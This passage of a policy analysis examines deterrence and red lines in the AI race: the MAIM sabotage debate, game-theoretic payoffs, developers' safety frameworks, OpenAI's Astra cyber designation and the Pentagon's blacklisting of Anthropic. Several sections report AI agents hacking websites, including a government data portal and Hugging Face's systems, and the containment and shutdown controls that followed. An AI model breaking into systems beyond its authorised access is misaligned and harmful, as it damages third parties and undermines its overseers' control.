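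Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs designing its own successors would clearly justify disruption. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, while another critic, David Abecassis, had suggested it might take days or weeks. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat to respond to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would be too vague to influence anyone, but they think governments could start with ambiguous lines and clarify them in talks.

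The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. Rivals may have left the American power grid alone for reasons unrelated to the nuclear threat. Both sides would also notice a blackout immediately, but not a gradual rise in automation. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, the rival can learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line. But if the rival learns where the line is only by being attacked, the threat has already failed to deter it.

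### Can a rival see a crossing?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold considers the difficulty of observing a rival's progress the main weakness of MAIM. Governments can track chips and data centres, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built for considerably less than leading American models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Arnold adds that many laboratories do the important work, and that a government trying to avoid sabotage has good reason to understate its progress.

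Spying meant to solve this problem can make matters worse, because an agent who learns how close a project is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. The target then can't tell whether its rival is spying to monitor the balance of power or to win the race.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers might hide data centres or spread a project across many small ones. Even when everyone knows about a project, a foreign government may misjudge what the AI can do. Rendall and colleagues were still writing in October 2026 that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

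Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They also think outsiders can see quite a lot, because the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that give off a lot of heat, and security at most laboratories is lax. The threat of sabotage could later persuade governments to accept inspections.

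MIRI calls this last argument circular. A government can't credibly threaten to punish a crossing it can't detect, but under MAIM it needs that threat to get the inspections that would detect one. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in, but the essay says this appears to be unprecedented and would likely meet resistance.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the uncertainty would exist without MAIM. But a government that plans to attack when it sees a red line crossed needs accurate information more than one that plans only to defend itself does.

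### Missed crossings and false alarms

The simple game introduced earlier shows how much visibility matters. The challenger gains 10 if the defender yields and loses 20 if the defender acts, so a full challenge is worthwhile when the chance of a response is below one-third. Suppose the defender would act 60 percent of the time after seeing a crossing. If it sees every crossing, a challenge is worth 10 − 30 × 0.6 = −8, and the threat deters. If it sees only half of them, the chance of a response falls to 30 percent and a challenge is worth 1, so the threat no longer deters even though the defender is just as willing to act on what it sees.

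This defender has to detect about 56 percent of crossings to deter a challenge. A defender more likely to act can deter one while detecting fewer crossings, but even a defender certain to act has to detect more than a third.

A nervous government could treat weaker evidence as proof. It would then catch more crossings, but it would also attack projects that had not crossed the line. If the defender wrongly sees a crossing in 40 percent of compliant projects and acts on 60 percent of these false alarms, a challenger that obeys has a 24 percent chance of being attacked and an average loss of 4.8.

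| Crossings the defender sees | Compliant projects it mistakes for crossings | Value of crossing the line | Value of keeping to it | Better choice for the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | −8 | 0 | Keep to the line |
| 50% | None | 1 | 0 | Cross |
| 80% | 20% | −4.4 | −2.4 | Keep to the line |
| 80% | 40% | −4.4 | −4.8 | Cross |

In the last row, the defender detects most crossings, but crossing still makes sense for the rival because obeying is no safer. The threat no longer includes the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs, that a rival who obeys will not be punished.

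False alarms would also be common if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 10 of 100 projects are real bids, and the defender detects 80 percent of those but wrongly suspects 20 percent of the rest. It would raise 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so more than two-thirds of its targets would be harmless. Arnold describes how this could lead to a spiral in which each side fears that its rival will think it is close to superintelligence and attack, giving each a reason to attack first.

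### Would sabotage set a project back long enough?

A sabotaged project that is delayed only briefly may still win the race. MIRI argues that developers watch training closely, would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. It estimates that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. Physical attacks might also leave much of the hardware intact. In the tabletop exercises described in MIRI's essay, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the exercises' designers assumed about sabotage.

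If two rivals sabotage each other, the leader may stay in front. Suppose one country needs 12 months to build superintelligence and its rival needs 18. If sabotage slows each country's progress by a quarter, they will need 16 and 24 months. The leader still finishes first, and its lead grows from six months to eight.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could do much more. Supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile, they write, that powerful states could block them for months or years. They add that protecting a project would take money and effort away from research. They want to hold back superintelligence only for some years, while governments build better ways of checking on each other. A government pursuing this aim would probably have to sabotage its rival repeatedly, risking retaliation each time.

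Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation raised a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubted that even a believable threat would deter a country, because it would end up without a project whether it gave the project up or a rival destroyed it, and so would lose about as much either way.

In the game, if sabotage leaves the challenger no worse off than obeying would, its loss is 0, and a bid is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain. If the challenger also loses 2 on the failed attempt, its payoffs match those of the cheap probe, and a bid is worthwhile until the chance of a response reaches five in six. A defender that sees every crossing and acts 60 percent of the time would not deter it. The defender would have to threaten something beyond the project itself to deter a determined rival. MIRI reaches the same conclusion and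 warns that such punishment would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival from racing. If governments tie the worst sabotage to the most dangerous methods, such as recursive self-improvement, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. They also argue that a rival reveals hostile intentions if it rejects inspections and keeps fortifying its project. They do not believe that a state would race at all costs if it faced such a response. The argument about safer methods is the stronger one, because it holds even for a rival that values superintelligence enormously. Fortification may not show hostile intentions, since a frightened government might fortify its data centres just to protect them.

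### Would the target retaliate?

Wildeford and Delaney think the target's threats could deter the sabotage. The 2018 American nuclear posture review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance, which may never happen, to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expect this, they have little reason to stop their project.

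In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They argue that MAIM doesn't need a reliable counterattack, because the sabotage comes first, and that it works even if nobody can tell who was responsible. They also regard sabotage as self-defence. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja say that phrase better describes a bid for total dominance. They expect other governments to accept sabotage more readily as they understand more about what superintelligence could do.

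This explains why the saboteur might feel justified, but not why the target would agree. A government that believed its project was commercial or defensive would probably see sabotage as an unprovoked attack. The nuclear threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite as proof that vague lines deter could also deter the sabotage they describe. If it protects the American power grid, it may protect American data centres too.

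Covert interference is less likely to provoke retaliation, because the target may blame a fault or be unable to identify the culprit. But a rival that never realises it was sabotaged can't take it as a warning. Actions higher on the ladder are clearer signals but more dangerous. This makes it hard to use the ladder as intended, to give the rival a series of warnings and time to stop.

### When ordinary progress looks like a test

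A state can deliberately test a red line only if it knows or suspects that the line exists. It might announce that AIs had designed a small new model without human help, then wait to see whether its rival protested. It might cancel an inspection or begin work on an underground data centre that it could later abandon. A small act of sabotage could also be a test, since the saboteur would learn whether the target noticed and how it reacted. Rushing to build superintelligence in secret would instead be an attempt to present the rival with a fait accompli, as Khrushchev tried to do with his missiles in Cuba.

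Ordinary commercial work can look much like these tests from the outside. Companies keep making AI better at programming because customers pay for it, and each improvement also helps them do AI research. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already show the early stages of self-reinforcing progress. Arnold imagines American officials who discover that China is stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service.

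Private companies make such mistakes more likely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on Chinese military writers who reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, by treating a private company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company could therefore alarm a foreign government with a product launch that Washington had neither ordered nor thought of as a signal.

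If a rival responds to such a launch with sabotage, the company's government may see the sabotage as a test of its own red lines. Both governments would then believe they were defending a line, though neither had intended to cross one.

### Reassuring a rival

Patell and Guest propose that the United States reduce the fear that makes preventive attacks attractive by convincing its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if powerful AI gave it the means. They argue that governments should compare this approach with the others, but don't claim it is the best. They criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that states can't trust one another with superintelligence and not considering whether states could build that trust.

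Their paper acknowledges two difficulties. The first is that a promise made today has to survive a large shift in power. An aggressive government that valued dominance at 1,000 and lost 50 by breaking its promise would still break it. A sunk cost of 50 would not show that a government was peaceful either, since an aggressive one would gladly accept that loss and wait. The second is that audience costs may be especially small here, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States at all.

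A government's intentions can also change. Suppose a rival is certain that the present American government is peaceful, but thinks there is a 15 percent chance each year that an aggressive one will permanently replace it. The rival would then put the chance that the government is still peaceful after four years at about 52 percent.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make domination difficult or impossible, including safeguards in the AI systems and limits on who may use them. Some of these depend on technology that does not exist yet. The task is easier if the rival is uncertain. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that AI can bring dominance, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get there first and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then destroy its rivals. The combined chance of destruction is 10 percent. If the rival would risk a war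 only above 8 percent, halving the 40 percent chance would prevent one by lowering the combined chance to 5 percent.

Two of RAND's three critics of MAIM have since developed alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient to discourage conflict. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, under which states would leave their projects vulnerable. Resilience would make a country less afraid of sabotage and so less inclined to strike first, but it would also protect a project that was really aimed at dominance.

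### A line that may become harder to watch

MIRI's essay recommends moving the line to something outsiders can monitor, such as chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, examines an agreement of this kind. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips to monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory.

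Crossing this line would be easier to detect than a recursion but less directly dangerous. A country could exceed the limit for harmless reasons, so punishment would be harder to justify, as with the early limits on uranium enrichment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also doubt that great powers would keep to a voluntary halt, because their armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. They think such an agreement would need verification and a threat to enforce it.

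Barnett worries mainly that governments may lose the ability to enforce any such limit, because inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips but may miss 30 chips in a room. Better algorithms are estimated to cut the computing needed for a given level of AI by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. At the highest, it would need fewer than 30 in two years.

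He considers some of these changes almost impossible to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few can run the finished model. The largest open models fit into about one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary portable drive. Once rivals know that a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. Sabotage would not solve this problem, because destroying the data centre would not destroy copies kept elsewhere.

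A closing window gives a worried government reason to negotiate limits while inspectors can still check them, as Barnett recommends, but also reason to attack while the rival's project is still large and visible. Barnett can't say when the window will close, because researchers don't understand AI development well enough to identify the point of no return.

### Has any government drawn a line?

Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly named a level of AI capability that would trigger sabotage or another forceful response, though either may have sent private warnings or made secret plans. Trump has publicly said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which describes a race more than it sets a red line. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Washington restricts the advanced chips that China can buy, but this is an attempt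 to slow China down rather than a threat tied to a particular step.

The closest thing to a shared red line concerns the use of AI. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted a more general statement from Xi, that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

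Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Bessent didn't define a "major operation" or name a penalty for breaking the agreement. It would also be very hard to monitor. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is still involved in the decision, and a foreign government couldn't see whether the officer was there at all. The agreement doesn't limit how capable an AI may become.

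### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi had already agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in the American one's use of the term "super intelligence" for the technology. In November Bessent said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he also expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release.

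The announcements left unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). They also had not announced a capability threshold or inspections.

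A channel could still prevent some mistakes. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. In the table above, the threat fails when the defender mistakes 40 percent of compliant projects for crossings, but works at 20 percent. If a phone call could clear up half of the false alarms, it would restore deterrence without making either side more willing to fight.

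The other side has to believe the call, however. Because AI agents sometimes break into computers on their own, a government that uses them for a deliberate probe could more believably call it an accident over the channel. To check that claim, the victim would need technical evidence from the company that ran the agents, and neither announcement requires anyone to provide it.

The two governments have kept competing in the meantime. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American commerce department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

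## AI developers' thresholds and usage limits, 2023–2026

The United States and China have not publicly limited how capable an AI system may become, but several AI developers have set limits for themselves in policies called safety frameworks. Each framework names capabilities that the developer considers dangerous and the safeguards it must have in place once a model reaches them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks.

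Developers also limit what customers may do with their models. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it. Two courts then issued opposite rulings on whether the blacklisting was lawful.

### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is fairly typical. OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model might help to kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area it defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

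A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before OpenAI releases it, so High is partly a deployment threshold. A model at the Critical level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

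OpenAI first runs automated tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that it has. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a criminal would try to get round the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people may later find ways to get more out of it. If the results are unclear, it can bring in experts or outside laboratories. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends what to do, and the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees them.

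Under the framework, the decision on whether a threshold has been crossed also "reflects holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how good the tests were. A high test score therefore doesn't automatically count as a crossing.

### A line that the developer draws around itself

Unlike a state that draws a red line to threaten someone else, a developer with a safety framework promises to restrain itself. The developer might therefore cross its own line, and it also judges whether it has done so and must act if it has.

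Breaking the promise could damage Anthropic's reputation with employees, customers and regulators, much as a leader who backs down is supposed to face audience costs. Anthropic has added procedures that make it harder to break the promise secretly. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as amended in July, employees can report violations anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. The board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company.

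But Anthropic can publish a new version of its safety framework on the day it takes effect. A safety framework leaves the decision whether to keep to its limits with the people most likely to give way, unlike Norway's 1949 directive to its officers.

The weaknesses that Altman and Miller found in nuclear red lines also apply to AI developers' thresholds. Outsiders mostly see the evidence a developer chooses to publish, so they can't easily verify that a threshold has been crossed. Thresholds can also be imprecise. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set one at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July.

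A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much and the pace it would otherwise expect, and automation is a plausible cause. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI systems doing research restored it, this wouldn't count under the July version, because overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate. That is sensible if the danger is runaway progress, but it means the company could come to depend heavily on AI systems for research without reaching the threshold. Anthropic also acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

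Some revisions correct mistakes. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it decided that it had set the threshold too low to justify them. It may well have been right. But a company also gains commercially from loosening a rule, and outsiders have little way to tell whether that or a better understanding of the risk mattered more.

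### What happens when a rival moves first

Both frameworks contain clauses about competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to show that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it.

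Anthropic's clauses apply to models that have crossed its automated research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. The promise lasts only until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If instead Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In other situations the policy does not require a delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" one.

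The two policies differ in what they require when a company can't tell what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place until it confirms that a rival has lowered its own. Anthropic has to delay only when it has good evidence about its rivals, and it expects that it often won't have enough.

Anthropic's lead clause also limits how long a pause can last. Suppose the company is six months ahead and regards a lead under two months as insignificant. If it pauses while its rivals continue at their usual pace, the promise expires after about four months, whether or not it has solved the safety problem.

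Here, a rival that crosses a red line releases the developer from its own promise, whereas a state that crosses one is supposed to be punished. The release may still discourage the rival, because a company that drops its safeguards to get ahead gains less if its competitor drops them too.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to keep strong safeguards. Safeguards slow a company down, so each would like to be the only one without them.

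| | B keeps its safeguards | B drops its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | 6 each | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A drops its safeguards | A gets 8, B gets 1 | 3 each |

If A promises to keep its safeguards whatever happens, B gets 8 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping them, so B drops them and A gets 1. If A's promise lapses as soon as B drops its safeguards, B gets only 3 by dropping them, so it does better by keeping them.

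A's threat to follow is easy to believe, because once B has dropped its safeguards, A gets 3 by following and only 1 by holding out. A state's threat to go to war over a small island is much harder to believe. B may instead doubt A's promise to keep its safeguards as long as B does, since A could get 8 by secretly dropping them. Schelling's point about assurances therefore applies more strongly here than to many military threats.

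To deter B, A also has to respond quickly. Suppose the two models compete for ten months, and B earns at a rate of 8 until A responds and 3 afterwards. If A responds after six months, B averages 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, the same as it would get by keeping its safeguards. If A takes any longer, B does better by dropping them. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation before it relaxes safeguards, which protects against acting on a rumour, but the time this takes makes the clause a weaker deterrent.

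A promise that depends on competitors' safeguards is more fragile when there are more competitors, because a single careless company could release all the others from their promises. If Anthropic had four competitors with highly capable models, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping strong safeguards, the chance that all four would do so would be about 66 percent.

The payoffs don't include the harm to everyone else. Suppose a model with safeguards has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a model without them has a 5 percent chance. When only B has dropped its safeguards, the combined chance is about 6 percent. If A drops its safeguards too, the chance rises to nearly 10 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should then stop A from following B, even though A would gain by doing so.

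The answer may be different if the danger comes from criminals rather than from the models themselves. If company A's model refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can use company B's, so A's safeguards might prevent little once B has dropped its own. They would still help against an accident with A's model. A company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has done so should therefore have to explain which kind of danger it means.

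### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its safeguards. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

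On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to the industry-wide measures only under the clauses described above. The first group includes publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and setting public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was a response to what it had learned over more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

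The main reason Anthropic gives in the policy is that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. In the game, this is the outcome in which A holds out alone and gets 1.

However, Anthropic's policy acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen" and describes the change as preparation for it. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and added a clause like OpenAI's, which would have bound it until a rival went ahead without comparable safeguards. That would have given rivals more reason to keep their own safeguards. But waiting might have forced Anthropic to rewrite its policy in a hurry, under much greater commercial pressure.

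Anthropic could always amend the policy, so the old pledge was never irrevocable, though many people had understood it as unconditional. The company avoided breaking the rule by changing it before it applied. A president who has publicly drawn a red line can't do that. The press still treated the change as a broken promise, and people have less reason to rely on the promises that remain.

In some respects the policy has become stricter since February. An April amendment gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because competitors' models are risky too, both the board and the trust have to approve the risk report. These rules make it harder for executives to use rivals as an excuse, but they don't set a limit on acceptable risk.

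### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

OpenAI had to apply its own threshold in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. This may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing development of one of its own models over cyber risks.

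In July some of OpenAI's agents, though not Astra, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring increased the computing OpenAI needed by about 20 percent.

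On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, the first it had placed at that level. It later released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

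Whether OpenAI kept its promise is less clear. The framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed Astra when it only suspected that the model had crossed the threshold, and by the time it confirmed this, it may have had the safeguards it thought necessary. OpenAI itself judged both whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate. A stricter reader could argue that a company that "cannot rule out" a crossing should already have stopped.

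OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. According to Constantin, OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August, two weeks before the designation. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new version of the framework among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI therefore seems to have been working out its rules for Critical models while already developing one.

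Still, the company delayed an important product while its rivals kept working, and it accepted a large increase in computing costs. It doesn't appear to have invoked its clause on competitors. These decisions are better evidence of commitment than any wording in the framework, because a developer that cared only about speed would not have made them. But nobody outside the company can say how much they were due to the threshold and how much to the Hugging Face break-in, which would have alarmed the company even without a framework.

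In September OpenAI paused training again after further incidents involving its agents, the Associated Press reported. On 18 November it published more detailed safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains models in environments without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

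The automatic stop is closer to a tripwire than anything in the 2025 framework because it takes effect without executives first judging the evidence. A machine can enforce it because it covers a narrow, observable event. Nobody has yet found an equally simple signal that a model has become too capable.

### Letting outsiders watch

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed on its own to one of the essay's proposals, allowing outside evaluators to work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. One company's restraint prompted a promise of restraint from its rival, the reverse of what happens under a release clause.

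Evaluators could help B see that A is keeping its safeguards, which is the hardest part of the game to believe. B would then have less reason to fear that A will drop them secretly. How much evaluators help depends on what they can see and publish, and on whether they report before or after a model is released.

Anthropic's July policy requires an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and its public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their comments. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to respond, so Anthropic could act before they do.

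An evaluator who finds that a threshold has been crossed also can't stop the company from changing its rule. A law could, and it would bind the company's rivals too. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Until Congress acts, OpenAI will support state laws, including a California bill on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. A company that loses business by restraining itself has a commercial reason to want its competitors under the same rules, though the rules may still be good.

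### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's limits on military use concern what people do with a model rather than how capable it is. The company did not allow the armed forces to use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed, but months of negotiations failed. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented. Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

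The Pentagon tested Anthropic's limits deliberately, in that it knew where they were and demanded that Anthropic give them up. But it wanted freedom to use the models, and learning how firmly Anthropic would hold its position was at most a by-product.

Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger military operations, for example if a model refused a task or shut down during one. He and Trump accused the company of risking American lives for ideology. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its views, and estimated its lost business in the billions of dollars.

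Each side's practical argument has some merit. A commander wants to know that software will work when needed, and doesn't want a supplier deciding which orders the software can help carry out. A supplier that thinks its product will fail at a lethal task has good reason not to sell it for that task.

The possibility of going to court can weaken such a threat. Suppose a supplier would lose 8 by dropping its limits, mainly in the trust of its staff and other customers, and 5 by losing the contract. If the customer can only cancel the contract, the supplier keeps its limits. Now suppose the customer can also blacklist the supplier, causing a further loss of 20. If the blacklisting is certain to stand, the supplier would lose 25 by refusing, so it gives way. If there is only a 10 percent chance that the courts will let the blacklisting stand, the supplier would lose 7 on average by refusing,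 so it still keeps its limits. On these figures, the threat works only if the blacklisting has more than a 15 percent chance of standing.

Anthropic refused, so it either expected to win in court or valued its limits very highly. Its losses make the refusal much stronger evidence of resolve than a published policy would be.

Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause only weeks before the designation. It argued then that holding back alone achieves little if competitors go ahead. The same argument could apply to military limits, since the Pentagon can buy from another company. Anthropic may have seen a difference because it would lose one kind of business by declining a particular use, but could lose its place among the leading developers by pausing for a long time. The usage limits also apply to a definite act by a known customer, which makes a decision harder to put off than one about whether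 a model has crossed a vague threshold.

### The contract that OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a statement of 2 March, OpenAI (2026) described language added to the agreement under which the military would not use OpenAI's tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use the tools without a new agreement.

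The Pentagon was therefore willing to accept some written limits. The added language begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon may have preferred limits tied to existing law over limits that a company sets and interprets. The two companies may also have proposed different terms. OpenAI's statement gives only the company's side, and its language on surveillance doesn't settle what the military may do with autonomous weapons.

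A competing supplier makes it easier for the Pentagon to tolerate any one company's refusal, and it means Anthropic can lose the contract by holding to a limit without preventing the use. The Pentagon could also have responded to the refusal just by changing suppliers, which makes the blacklisting harder to explain as a practical necessity.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately, and the courts disagreed about why the government had acted.

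| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who decided | Judge Rita Lin | Three judges, by 2 to 1 |
| Law used for the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on buying technology |
| Result | Struck the designation down | Upheld the designation |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's views on AI safety | Because the contract negotiations had failed |

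Judge Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

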